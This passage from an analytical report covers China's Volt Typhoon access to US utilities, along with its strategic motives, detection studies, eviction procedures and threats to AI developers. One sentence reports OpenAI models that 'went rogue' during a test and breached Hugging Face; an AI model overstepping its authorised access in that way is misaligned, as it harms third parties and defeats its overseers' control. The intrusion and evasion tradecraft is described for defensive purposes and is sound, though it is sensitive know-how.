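Even recoverable damage could matter to a deployment. According to the same assessment, Chinese officials recognize that an amphibious invasion of Taiwan would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. They would therefore value even a few days' delay to American ships and aircraft. A port can catch up after losing power for two days in an ordinary month, but if it loses power while ships are loading for a war, they may arrive two days late for the most important fighting. The attacker therefore has good reason to save its access until a deployment begins.

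The 2026 assessment states that China and Russia are continuing to pre-position. The 2025 edition named Volt Typhoon, but the 2026 passages on China and on cyber threats do not, nor do they list the aims of an attack. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understated the cyber risk. However, the agencies wrote in 2025 that Beijing "could consider" attacks and in 2026, more strongly, that the United States "probably would face" them if it intervened.

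The evidence that China would want to alarm the public comes partly from Chinese military textbooks. Recorded Future's *From Coercion to Invasion* draws on books from the army's Academy of Military Science and its National Defense University. The company concludes that China's aims in a cyber war almost certainly include disrupting civilian infrastructure, shocking Taiwanese decision-makers and weakening their will to fight. That finding concerns Taiwan, so applying it to the American public is an inference.

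Few American readers can check such interpretations for themselves. Western specialists closely study each edition of the best-known textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*. But a new edition had no English translation when copies began reaching them in 2014, according to CIMSEC's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*.

An attacker who wants to delay a military deployment needs access to the particular utility that serves a port or base, while one who wants to cause alarm can target almost any town, as long as people elsewhere hear about it. An outage in Littleton, Massachusetts, would not delay a ship, but it might frighten people in other small towns. The aim of causing alarm may therefore explain some of the victims far from the Pacific, though opportunism may also explain them.

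Alarm could also backfire. Americans who had seen little reason to fight for Taiwan might change their minds after China cut off their water.

### Deterrence by threat

Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has developed the fullest account of how China might use such access as a threat. In an interview with The Wire China, she said that all nuclear-armed states face the problem of how to coerce opponents with military power without starting a nuclear war. Russia relies on nuclear threats and the United States on strong conventional forces. China, she argues, combines a restrained nuclear policy with cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons, and precise conventional missiles. She calls this "strategic substitution" because China uses these weapons where other states rely on nuclear or conventional forces.

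Cunningham traces the cyber part of the policy to 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. The United States said the bombing was an accident. China's leader, Jiang Zemin, ordered the army to find ways to strengthen the country's defenses. In the meetings that followed, the army looked for quick solutions and chose cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons.

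Cunningham describes two ways China could threaten the United States. It could damage American society directly, for example by disrupting infrastructure, which US officials believe is Volt Typhoon's purpose. It could also raise the risk of nuclear war by attacking networks and satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The United States would then have to choose between accepting the damage and escalating. Cunningham thinks China believes it cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, but she warns that China may underestimate American resolve.

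Her account relies mainly on memoirs, speeches, chronologies, teaching materials and interviews with Chinese experts. It is good evidence about Chinese strategy in general but little evidence of what Volt Typhoon's operators have orders to do. According to Princeton University Press' page for her book, *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, only China has given these weapons such a prominent role. In a review of the same title, Kania (2025) calls the book a critical contribution to understanding China's military posture.

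Chinese writing on this subject is hard to interpret partly because English versions often use "deterrence" for *weishe*, a term Xi Jinping has used in setting goals for the army. *Understanding Weishe* (2025), an article from the US Marine Corps University, explains that the word combines deterrence with compellence and may be closer to "coercion". Deterrence means persuading someone not to act, and compellence means making them do something, such as withdraw. A Chinese text that recommends *weishe* may therefore be recommending compellence as well as deterrence.

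The Chinese author Yuan, whose writings the Council on Foreign Relations summarizes, describes two occasions on which a state can deter an enemy by attacking. It can strike important defensive networks when it thinks the enemy is about to start a war, or it can retaliate when the enemy is using cyberattacks to deter it. The attacks range from propaganda on mobile phones and interrupted television broadcasts to damage to telecommunications networks and power grids. Yuan says commanders have to choose the right intensity, and that they have to study the networks beforehand and install backdoors and logic bombs (programs that do damage when a set condition is met).

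Yuan's advance preparation resembles what American agencies accuse Volt Typhoon of doing, except that the agencies have not reported logic bombs in the victims' control systems. They found that the group had mostly stolen passwords and gathered information about the victims' networks.

### Why a threat and a surprise attack conflict

A threat can deter the United States only if American leaders know about it and believe China can carry it out, but a wartime attack on a port's electricity works best if nobody at the utility suspects an intruder has access. If China proved that it could switch off a particular substation, the utility would search its network and might cut off that access within days.

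A state that reveals how it would carry out a particular cyberattack helps the victim prevent it. Other weapons do not have this problem to the same degree. War on the Rocks gives the example of a government that shows a missile on television. Observers learn that the missile exists, but this does little to help them stop it.

Cunningham also says that a state has to signal something to its opponents to benefit from a threat. Yet China does not officially acknowledge having offensive cyber capabilities, and it denies that Volt Typhoon is a state group. A threat also needs a condition. American leaders would need to know what would trigger the attack and believe that the power would stay on if they kept out of the war.

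China has several partial solutions. It could make a vague threat without naming a target, which may be what its officials did in Geneva, if the American interpretation of that meeting is right. It could carry out a small attack to suggest that a larger one would follow. It could reveal one secret method to make its claim to have others more believable. Harvard's Belfer Center published a proposal for using zero-days to make cyber coercion work. A state that demonstrated one would probably lose it once the maker issued a fix, but its opponent would have to wonder how many more the state had.

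American warnings may have done much of this signaling for China. In 2024 the agencies announced that they had found the group in several sectors, which helped those victims remove it. The announcement also showed the American public that China could enter such networks and that there were probably other victims. China lost some footholds, but its threat became more believable without it having to admit anything.

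Jonathan Condra argued in 2023 that Volt Typhoon's stealth is evidence against the access being meant as a threat. Stealth is more consistent with a planned surprise attack or an option held in reserve. Any deterrent effect probably came later, once the access was public.

### Keeping the option open

China may not have decided to use the access. The U.S. Intelligence Community judges that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. They would prefer to achieve it without force. Meanwhile, the army is developing plans and capabilities to take the island in case it is ordered to.

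Access to infrastructure fits this kind of planning because it takes a long time to prepare. An army that waited for the order before looking for a way into a water plant would probably be too late, so it has to start years before its leaders know whether they will want the attack. According to Cunningham, China's top military leadership keeps tight control over the use of these weapons. The people who renew the passwords to keep that access may not know whether anyone will ever use it.

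Keeping an option open requires fewer assumptions than the other three explanations. The state only has to believe that access might be useful one day, while delay, alarm and deterrence each depend on how it expects the United States to respond. But even unused access can affect a crisis, because a leader who could disrupt American ports may take a risk over Taiwan that he would otherwise avoid.

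### How long the footholds last

A state that waits will lose some of its access as victims change passwords and replace equipment, and as investigators find intruders. Access is almost useless once the victim cuts it off, whereas a thief who has copied an AI model still has the copy after being caught.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a state loses half of its footholds each year. The chance that a given foothold survives five years is then 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If the state has 20 footholds and each survives independently, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − (1 − 0.5^5)^20, or about 47 percent. With 100 footholds, it is about 96 percent.

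A state with many weak footholds can therefore be fairly sure of keeping at least one, but it cannot choose which. Of 100 footholds, about three would remain on average, and they might be in towns of no military importance. They could still cause alarm or support a threat, but they would do little to delay a fleet unless one happened to be in a system serving a port the fleet needed.

Independence is also a poor assumption. If the group entered dozens of victims through the same flaw or used the same file names at all of them, one advisory could help every victim at once. Suppose that each year there is a 20 percent chance of a disclosure that closes all the footholds, and that ordinary losses are lower than before, so each foothold still has a 50 percent chance of surviving the year. The results change as follows:

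| Number of footholds | Chance that at least one survives five years, if losses are independent | The same chance, with a shared risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 47% | 28% |
| 100 | 96% | 33% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 33% |

When footholds share a risk, adding more soon stops helping. The chance of getting through five years without a disclosure is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, and the chance of keeping access can't exceed that, however many footholds there are.

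Varying the methods of access helps more than adding footholds. If the state divides 100 footholds into five groups of 20 that use unrelated methods, and each group faces its own 20 percent risk of disclosure, the chance that at least one foothold survives rises to about 81 percent. Volt Typhoon has some of this variety. It has used several makers' products and two relay networks, and it seems to keep both stolen passwords and web shells. Real advisories are also less effective than the one in the example, since many owners never act on them. The actual chance of survival is probably between the figures in the table's two columns.

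A state can keep its access longer by renewing it. Suppose that returning regularly to steal current passwords cuts the yearly loss of footholds from 50 to 20 percent, including those lost because victims detect the visits. The chance that one foothold lasts five years then rises from 3 to 33 percent, and a state with 20 independent footholds is almost certain to keep at least one. The state can also replace the footholds it loses. If it begins with 20, loses ten a year and gains ten a year, it will still have about 20 after five years, although few will be the original ones.

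New break-ins also reduce the effect of a disclosure. If a disclosure closes all of a state's access once every five years and the state needs six months to rebuild, it lacks access for only about a tenth of the time. The danger for China would be a disclosure just before a war, which would leave no time to rebuild. That gives the United States a reason to withhold some of what it knows until a crisis, although doing so would leave victims exposed in the meantime.

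The same timing could push China to attack early. If its leaders expected an advisory that would close many of their footholds, they would have to use the access soon or risk losing it. The Jamestown Foundation says the Chinese army's approach to information and cyber warfare consistently favors striking first. A disclosure meant to prevent an attack might then bring it forward, at least if China had already largely decided to fight.

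### American preparations against Iran and Russia

The United States has reportedly made similar preparations. In February 2016, David Sanger and Mark Mazzetti reported in the New York Times on Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defenses, communications systems and important parts of its power grid if diplomacy over its nuclear program failed and war followed. Officials told them that the preparations involved thousands of people and included placing electronic implants in Iranian networks. The government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement.

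Nitro Zeus is one of the clearest reported examples of a state preparing access for a war and then not using it. It shows that a state can make real and expensive preparations against civilian services without having decided to attack. If Iranian investigators had found the implants in 2014, they could reasonably have concluded that an attack on their grid was coming.

The Russian case was more like a threat. In June 2019, Sanger and Nicole Perlroth reported in the same newspaper that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware in the systems that run Russia's power grid. Their sources described the move partly as a warning. Officials at the National Security Council told the reporters that they had no security concerns about the article's details, which suggested that Washington did not mind if Moscow read it. President Trump denied the report and called it "a virtual act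 of treason".

Both stories rely mainly on anonymous officials, so outsiders know less about these operations than about Volt Typhoon, whose victims American agencies examined directly. Cunningham argues that the United States mostly uses such weapons to support its conventional and nuclear forces and has less need than China to use them for coercion, though that difference may matter little to people whose electricity is cut off. If the reports are accurate, the United States can still object to the scale of China's intrusions or to its choice of small water utilities, but it cannot easily claim that only China holds access to a rival's grid.

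### The cybersecurity dilemma

Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cyber conflict, described the problem that such operations create in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). He adapted the security dilemma, an older idea from international relations, in which one state arms to protect itself and its neighbor feels threatened and arms too. Both can end up less safe, even if neither wanted a war.

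According to Buchanan, states have two reasons to enter each other's networks early. An attack takes a long time to prepare, so a state that might want one later must start early. A state may also break into a rival's networks for defense, such as to learn how the rival plans to attack. A victim that finds the intruder cannot easily tell whether the purpose is defense, a contingency plan or an imminent attack. If the victim assumes the worst, it may break into the intruder's networks in return, which leaves the intruder with the same uncertainty.

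An imminent attack is harder to recognize when it will come through a computer network than when it will come from an army. A government can see tanks leave a depot and move toward its border, which gives it some warning. An intruder who already holds a working password looks much the same on the day before an attack as in the previous three years.

A defensive purpose is hard to believe for Volt Typhoon, because China would learn nothing about American plans to hack it from a water utility's pump controls. The access could still be meant for either a contingency or a planned attack. In both cases the intruders would steal the account database, look for a route to the operational technology (OT) and return to renew their passwords. Renewing access at many utilities in the same week or sending test commands to breakers would be more worrying. But a company can see only its own network, and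 the government knows only about the intrusions that someone has found.

The American judgment that China has no current plan to invade in 2027 must therefore be based mostly on other kinds of intelligence. It is also little guide to China's plans for 2030, when the same footholds, or their replacements, might still work.

Buchanan's argument best explains how two states that would both prefer peace could frighten each other. But if China does intend to take Taiwan by force, the American fear is correct, and reassurance would not remove the danger. The United States has to prepare for that possibility without knowing what China intends.

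### Whether holding access breaks UN norms

In 2015, experts from twenty governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, agreed at the United Nations on voluntary norms for how states use information technology. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the experts' report.

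On a literal reading, an intruder who steals passwords but leaves the pumps running has not broken this norm, because the intruder has damaged nothing and the public still has water. The norms do not mention holding access for later use. The phrase about international law also leaves room for some wartime attacks. The laws of war can permit a strike on a substation that supplies a military base if the harm to civilians is not excessive.

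The counterargument is that the norm would protect very little if states could prepare every step of an attack on a water system and still comply until the water supply failed. Under another norm from the same report, states should cooperate to prevent practices that may threaten international peace and security, and hidden access to a rival's power grid is arguably such a practice. But that wording is so general that it could also cover much ordinary espionage, which the governments that agreed to it did not intend to give up.

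The UN Charter's binding ban on the use of force also covers threats of force. It could apply if China threatened to use its access to cause deadly or highly destructive outages in the United States, but secret access that nobody has mentioned would be hard to call a threat. Some governments, including France, hold that breaking into another country's systems can itself violate its sovereignty. Britain has rejected a separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace.

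The Jamestown Foundation doubts that negotiated norms would restrain the Chinese army, whose strategic thinking blends peacetime with wartime and anticipates attacks on civilian infrastructure. It also reports that the army appears interested in cyber arms control as awareness of China's own vulnerability grows. An explicit ban on holding access would also constrain the United States, and neither country could check the other's compliance without searching, or breaking into, the networks where the access might be.

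## Finding intruders who do nothing, and removing them

A utility can remove an intruder without knowing what the intruder is waiting for, but it has to find them first. This is hard because most security software looks for attacks, and Volt Typhoon spends most of its time in a network without attacking anything.

### Why antivirus software finds so little

Antivirus software works largely by comparing files with signatures, which are patterns from earlier attacks, such as a piece of a malicious program's code or the hash of a whole file. Security teams also keep lists of addresses and file names that attackers have used. These methods work only if an attacker reuses something that defenders have already identified.

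A stolen password has no signature to detect, because it is the same string of characters whoever types it. The Windows tools that copy the account database are also used legitimately for backup and maintenance, so blocking them would disrupt that work. The relay networks give the group new IP addresses faster than defenders can list the old ones. CISA and its partners acknowledge that the usual technical indicators are mostly missing from this kind of intrusion.

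Some of the group's tools are easier to spot. In one case the intruders put an outdated copy of a genuine Windows file in an unusual folder and used it to extract password hashes from a server's memory. Antivirus software may accept the file because it is genuine, but a search for system files in the wrong folders would find it. The group also compressed its tunneling program with a packer, which changes the pattern a signature has to match.

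### Logs, baselines and searches

Threat hunters assume an intruder is already inside and search the organization's records for traces, instead of waiting for an alarm. They need records that go back far enough, and they need to know what ordinary administration looks like on that network.

Each computer keeps its own log. An intruder who signs in through the VPN, opens a session on a file server and then copies the account database from the domain controller leaves evidence on three machines. A hunter who can search all the logs in one place can match the entries by time and account and see that they belong to one intrusion. Central storage also protects the evidence, because clearing a server's log does not automatically clear the copy. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists central access as one of four priorities for logging, along with an approved policy, secure storage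 and a plan for detecting relevant threats.

Volt Typhoon stole one victim's account database twice in nine months. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would never have records of both thefts at once, and a single copy of the database is easy to mistake for a backup. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that the recommendations accompanying the findings on Silent Train included keeping logs longer.

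A baseline describes which accounts normally administer which machines, from which devices, at what times and with which commands. Many organizations have never made one. CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques* warns that weaknesses in network defenses make it hard to tell an intruder from an administrator, even at organizations with more mature security.

A long intrusion can also spoil the baseline. If the intruders arrived five years ago, a baseline drawn from last year's logs will include their visits as normal activity. Hunters can reduce this problem by asking administrators to explain the log entries instead of only counting how often they occur. Even a login that recurs every three months deserves attention if nobody remembers making it.

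Some searches need little or no baseline. Hunters can look for cleared security logs, near-simultaneous logins from distant places, and unexpected files in temporary folders. CISA and its partners also recommend gait, a free program from Sandia National Laboratories that measures the timing of network connections. A relay may answer some messages itself and pass others on to the machine behind it. If the relay replies in 20 milliseconds but the encrypted session takes 250, for example, the user is probably much farther away than the relay's address suggests. Employees use proxies too, so this result does not identify Volt Typhoon.

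### One login from an unfamiliar laptop

Suppose a network administrator at a water utility usually connects to the VPN from her work laptop on weekday mornings. At 10 a.m. one Tuesday, someone signs in to her account with the correct password, from an IP address in the same city but on a laptop that has never connected before. This does not trigger alerts for foreign or night-time logins. The utility can spot the intruder's login only by comparing it with a baseline of the devices each administrator uses.

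An analyst would check whether the utility owns the laptop, whether the administrator's usual laptop was connected at the same time, and what the new laptop did next. The analyst would then phone her rather than write, because an intruder might be reading her email.

Most such logins have an innocent explanation. The administrator may have a new laptop, or someone may have reinstalled Windows on the old one, so that the VPN no longer recognizes it. Suppose 40 people at the utility use the VPN and each connects from an unfamiliar device twice a year. That produces 80 false alarms a year. If an intruder sets off one alert in that year, only 1 of the 81 alerts is real. An analyst who has dismissed 60 alerts in a row may not look closely at the next.

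Combining signs makes an alert more likely to be correct. If one in ten of the innocent logins leads to a session on the domain controller, and the intruder's login does too, an alert that requires both the login and the session will go off nine times a year, once for the intruder. But it will miss an intruder who only tests the password and signs out, which is all that some of Volt Typhoon's return visits require.

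A baseline of devices may be no help against an attack through a control plane, because the commands come from a system that sends such commands every day. A hunter would have to ask whether anyone in IT had a reason to send a particular file.

### Two tests of detection

Software can help separate malicious commands from harmless ones. Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, trained a model to do this for Windows commands. The model analyzes each command as words and as characters, because attackers can disguise commands by encoding them or splitting them up. It also examines up to five commands together, since several harmless-looking commands can add up to an attack.

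The data consisted of 7,049 commands, 436 of them malicious. The harmless ones came from the logs of 50 workstations, published administrative scripts and automated tasks. The malicious ones came from other hacking groups' campaigns, security exercises and a catalog of Windows tools that attackers abuse. A separate test used 50 commands from Microsoft's and CISA's accounts of Volt Typhoon and 50 matching harmless uses of the same tools. SENTINEL caught 94 percent of the malicious commands and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones.

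The study also shows why a detector's overall accuracy can mislead a buyer. The main data contained about 15 harmless commands for every malicious one, so a program that called everything harmless would be right about 94 percent of the time. The researchers compared SENTINEL with simpler methods, including TF-IDF, which weighs how often words occur, and BERT, a language model:

| Method | Accuracy on the main validation data | Volt Typhoon commands caught |
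|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 98.7% | 50% |
| BERT | 99.3% | 58% |
| SENTINEL | 99.4% | 94% |

A detector that flags 10 percent of harmless commands would overwhelm the people who have to check the alerts. On the validation data, SENTINEL caught 81.8 percent of malicious commands with false alarms limited to one per 1,000 harmless commands. But those data contained only about 1,000 harmless commands, so the limit allowed about one false alarm in total.

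Even that rate might be too high for a real network. Suppose an organization's computers run 100,000 commands a day, and an intruder runs ten during a visit. The organization would get about 100 false alarms and eight real ones that day. If each takes 20 minutes to check, analysts would need about 36 hours to check them all. On days without a visit, they would still get about 100 false alarms.

Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge that the Volt Typhoon test was very small and that about a quarter of its malicious commands resembled some in the training data. SENTINEL's most serious limitation for finding this group is that it analyzes commands together only if they fall within the same hour, so it cannot connect a password test in March with a database theft in June.

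*StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) tested existing detection products against people trying to avoid them. Twelve teams, mostly from professional security companies, attacked copies of a simulated company network that included a controller for a water pump. They lost points for every alert they set off. The teams used all 28 of the Volt Typhoon techniques in CISA's advisory that could apply in the test network.

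Of 32 techniques the researchers analyzed, 11 set off no alert in any of seven detector setups. Before the event, the organizers had written custom rules for the two free tools and confirmed that these caught every planned attack. Much of the gap between that test and the results therefore probably arose because the attackers could vary their methods. They could also see the alerts almost immediately, which real intruders seldom can, but the network had very little ordinary user activity to hide in.

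Kern and colleagues measured the share of alerts that were false, while SENTINEL's figure is the share of harmless events that caused an alert, so the two are not comparable. Across the three teams they examined, 68 to 95 percent of alerts from the free tool Wazuh were false. One commercial product had no false alarms, and for another, 22 to 33 percent of alerts were false. The paper's summary also gives a rate above 90 percent for the second free tool, Suricata, but the detailed results show at most 14 percent. The commercial products raised fewer false alarms overall but missed more of the attacks.

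### How to evict an intruder

An eviction has to close every foothold. Combining the agencies' instructions with the need to surprise the intruder gives this order:

1. Find every foothold. Investigators list the accounts, web shells, tunnels and altered devices through which the intruder could return. If they need to limit the danger without alerting the intruder, they can reduce the powers of the stolen accounts.
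2. Cut them together. The organization disconnects its network from the internet, or stops all non-essential traffic if it cannot disconnect without interrupting a critical service.
3. Reset all credentials. This covers every user in the domain, local accounts on individual machines, and the passwords and keys that control network devices.
4. Repair or replace the devices at the network's edge. Staff check both the settings a device is using and those it will load after a restart, update its software, and replace it if the maker no longer supports it.
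5. Reconnect and watch for a return. Managers decide when they trust the work enough to go back online, and investigators look for attempts to use the old accounts.

Administrators have to reset the password of krbtgt, a built-in Windows account, twice. The domain uses this account's key to protect the tickets that prove a user has signed in. An intruder who stole the key with the account database can forge a ticket for any user. The domain stores both the current password and the previous one, so a forged ticket may keep working after a single reset. Administrators have to wait until every domain controller has received the first change before making the second.

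Skipping steps can leave the victim worse off. Suppose a utility's IT worker deletes a web shell from the firewall but does nothing else. The intruder can still sign in to the VPN with a stolen password, and on the next visit sees that the web shell is gone and realizes someone has been looking. The intruder may read the administrator's email to learn how much the utility found, and can then delete more logs, install a different foothold and stay away for six months. The KV-botnet's operators reacted similarly, trying to reinfect routers within days of the FBI's clean-up.

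Investigators can easily miss a foothold. If an intruder has four and investigators have an independent 80 percent chance of finding each, their chance of finding all four is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent.

Waiting to find the rest is also risky, because the intruder could disrupt the plant in the meantime. CISA and its partners tell victims to take the countermeasures immediately, starting with cutting the internet connection. This disables any foothold that depends on the connection, including those investigators have not found, and gives them time to search. It does not close a separate route such as a cellular gateway to a pumping station. A utility with an intruder close to its control systems has good reason to disconnect at once, but a company with an intruder on an office server far from those systems may learn more by watching for a few days.

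### The dispute over whether the campaign failed

In July 2025, Kristina Walter, director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told a conference at Fordham University that Volt Typhoon's operators had "really failed" in their aim of staying quietly in American networks for a very long time. The Record's *NSA* (2025) reports that she gave few details. Her main evidence was that infrastructure owners had contacted the agencies after the 2024 advisory to say they had found the group and needed help.

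Brett Leatherman, the FBI's assistant director for cyber, said at the same event that publicity had forced the Chinese hackers to pull back and abandon methods. "We're never going to dismantle the CCP hacking apparatus," he said, referring to the Chinese Communist Party, but he argued that the government could bring victims relief.

Seven months later, Lee of Dragos said that the group was still very active. When The Record asked whether anyone could ever remove it completely from the American utilities it had attacked, he said there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". In March 2026, the Energy Department's Fitzsimmons warned in his interview with McDonnell that hackers were probably already lying in wait.

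DiMolfetta reported the newest claim in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, his report relied on two anonymous sources, who said that hackers had targeted Energy Department facilities over the past year and that several utilities had dealt with problems related to Volt Typhoon. The hackers may not have gotten into the facilities they targeted. These incidents are separate from the September 2024 break-ins at three of the department's national laboratories, which QTFY carried out, according to CyberScoop.

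The statements conflict less than they first seem to. Walter claimed that the group had failed to stay hidden, and the agencies did find it and give other victims the means to look for it. But the agencies also reported that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years, so it had stayed hidden from those organizations for years before it was found. Walter's claim also does not mean that the group has lost its access everywhere.

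Silent Train is stronger evidence against a broad claim of failure, because the group had already been using the network for about 20 months when Walter spoke. The shift to short-lived relays fits better with Leatherman's narrower claim that exposure forced the hackers to change their methods. But the group began building Silent Train before the FBI took down the KV-botnet, so the takedown did not prompt the group to start building it.

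Government agencies, like Dragos, had an interest in the answer. The NSA and FBI wanted to show that exposing hackers works, and the Energy Department was promoting its help for utilities. Lee's claim about sites nobody will find cannot be checked directly, because it is based on how few utilities can search thoroughly rather than on a count of hidden intrusions.

### Why counting victims cannot settle it

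A count of known victims depends on how many organizations the group entered and on how hard people looked. If investigators know of 300 victims, the true number could be 330 or 3,000. The count may also rise while the group is losing access, because more organizations are searching. American officials told The Record that any number they gave would probably be an underestimate.

The totals also combine past and current intrusions. A company that Lumen warned in 2024 may have removed the intruders within a week or ignored the message, but it remains in the total either way.

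In principle, investigators could estimate the number of undiscovered victims by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one search finds 200 victims and another finds 30, ten of whom are also on the first list. That overlap suggests that the first search found about a third of all victims, or 200 out of 600. But Lumen sees traffic that crosses its network, while Dragos mostly sees companies that hire it, so their lists would not be random samples of the same organizations. Neither has published a list needed for the comparison.

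A thorough search of randomly chosen utilities would give better evidence. If 3 percent of utilities were compromised and the search never missed an intruder, the chance of finding nothing at 100 utilities would be 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. Finding nothing would make a rate above 3 percent unlikely. But as many as 90 of 3,000 utilities could still be compromised at that rate, and real searches do miss intruders.

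### Small utilities and a smaller CISA

The United States has thousands of electric utilities with different budgets, IT support and security standards, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Washington research organization CSIS. Lee says some of the largest can already find and remove Volt Typhoon, but he thinks water utilities will probably never be able to. On the present course, he said, the country will have to accept that part of its infrastructure "is currently compromised and will remain compromised".

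A small network makes intruders harder to detect, even when the utility has money to spend. Kern and colleagues report that Darktrace and ExtraHop, two companies that sell anomaly detection, declined to take part in StealthCup because their products need about 500 devices to establish a meaningful baseline. The utility in Littleton discovered its intruders while installing new OT security tools, according to ITPro. A utility with one IT worker may never start such a project, and that worker would have to reset every password while also keeping the billing system running.

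Much of the official advice is voluntary. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to repair a product or search their networks, but the Volt Typhoon advisory only urges private companies and local utilities to do so. Mandatory cybersecurity standards cover the high-voltage grid but exclude much of the local distribution that small utilities run. Lee expects federal regulations over the next three to five years to help companies find intrusions.

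The government is less able to help than it was. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That January, the Trump administration dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major incidents. The board had not finished its inquiry into Salt Typhoon, and as of July, Just Security had found no sign that the administration had appointed new members. The Energy Department is trying to share more intelligence with utilities and help them test grid equipment for weaknesses, but utilities still need staff to act on the results.

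In June 2026, CISA's acting chief called major disruptions to infrastructure inevitable. Geller (2026) describes a wider shift in American strategy from preventing attacks to recovering from them. The Washington Times (2026) reports that CI Fortify, a new federal initiative, is partly a response to Volt Typhoon.

Planning for recovery makes sense if some footholds will stay hidden. A utility that can run its pumps by hand for a week has less to fear from a stolen password. Practicing manual operation is also more realistic for a small utility than analyzing thousands of commands, because its operators already know how the equipment works.

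## State intrusions into AI developers, for theft and for sabotage

A water utility with practiced operators can run its pumps by hand after an attack, but an AI developer has no similar way to recover from the theft of its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. The weights are the developer's most valuable property. Whoever copies them can run the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights against the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. It warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

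### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. As of October 2026, still nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. The report also warned that AI data centers might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

No public source documents Volt Typhoon, or any other state group, holding dormant access at an AI developer.

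The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has access to an AI developer that it is holding for a future crisis. Some utilities failed to notice Volt Typhoon for years, and an AI company that finds an intruder may not announce it. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, and the New York Times revealed the breach the following year. The hacker apparently did not reach training data or algorithms, and no public account attributes the breach to a state.

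A more serious claim comes from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. Perrigo described the report in a Time magazine article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote the report, spoke with national security officials and data center operators and learned of an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data center in which someone stole intellectual property. The article does not name the company or the thief, or say whether the stolen property included model weights.

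The incidents reported in 2026 include no confirmed break-in at an AI developer. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* reports that hackers whom the security company Proofpoint links to the Chinese government tried to steal an analyst's credentials. They posed as a senior Anthropic manager and asked the analyst for comments on military uses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The campaign targeted policy experts at think tanks, law firms and universities, and Proofpoint found no confirmed break-in. QTFY broke into three Energy Department laboratories, which are government research centers rather than AI companies.

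In September 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI as a security test and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). If they could get that far, a well-funded intelligence service might have too. Gokmen (2026) reports in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* that OpenAI's own models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a test.

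### Chinese intrusions into technology companies

Groups linked to China carried out more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). That sector includes far more than AI developers, and CrowdStrike names no AI laboratory among the victims. It says only that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China.

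The 58 percent is Chinese groups' share of intrusions by states, so it does not show how many there were. It could rise because Chinese groups attacked more often or because other states attacked less. CrowdStrike also attributes 47 percent of the sector's state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations, in which a person types commands inside the network, to one North Korean group. The two shares add up to 105 percent, so they must be shares of different totals.

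The North Korean group Famous Chollima gets its members hired as remote IT workers under false identities. CrowdStrike thinks the group mainly wants their salaries. But a state that used the same method at an AI developer would have valid credentials from the first day, without having to attack a firewall.

The Chinese group that behaves most like Volt Typhoon is the one CrowdStrike calls Warp Panda. It repeatedly targeted North American technology companies, exploited flaws and kept its access. CrowdStrike presents this as intelligence collection. The lasting access is consistent with that, since a spy also wants to stay inside a company whose products keep changing.

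CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, and it makes stronger claims in its advertising. In a press release about the same report, CrowdStrike (2026) states that Chinese groups are stepping up espionage to steal AI capabilities that China cannot build fast enough. Chinese interest in American AI is plausible, but these figures do not show how many attacks targeted AI developers or whether anyone succeeded in stealing a model.

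### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy much of what an AI model does without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers until it responds in a similar way. This costs less than training a model from scratch, according to Just Security.

Distillation is often legitimate. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics use the technique too. The dispute is about companies that violate a competitor's terms of use by distilling its model, often through false accounts.

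Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse of Claude over the previous eight months, including distillation. Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories in China. The largest, which it attributed to the technology company Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's reply) between May and July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

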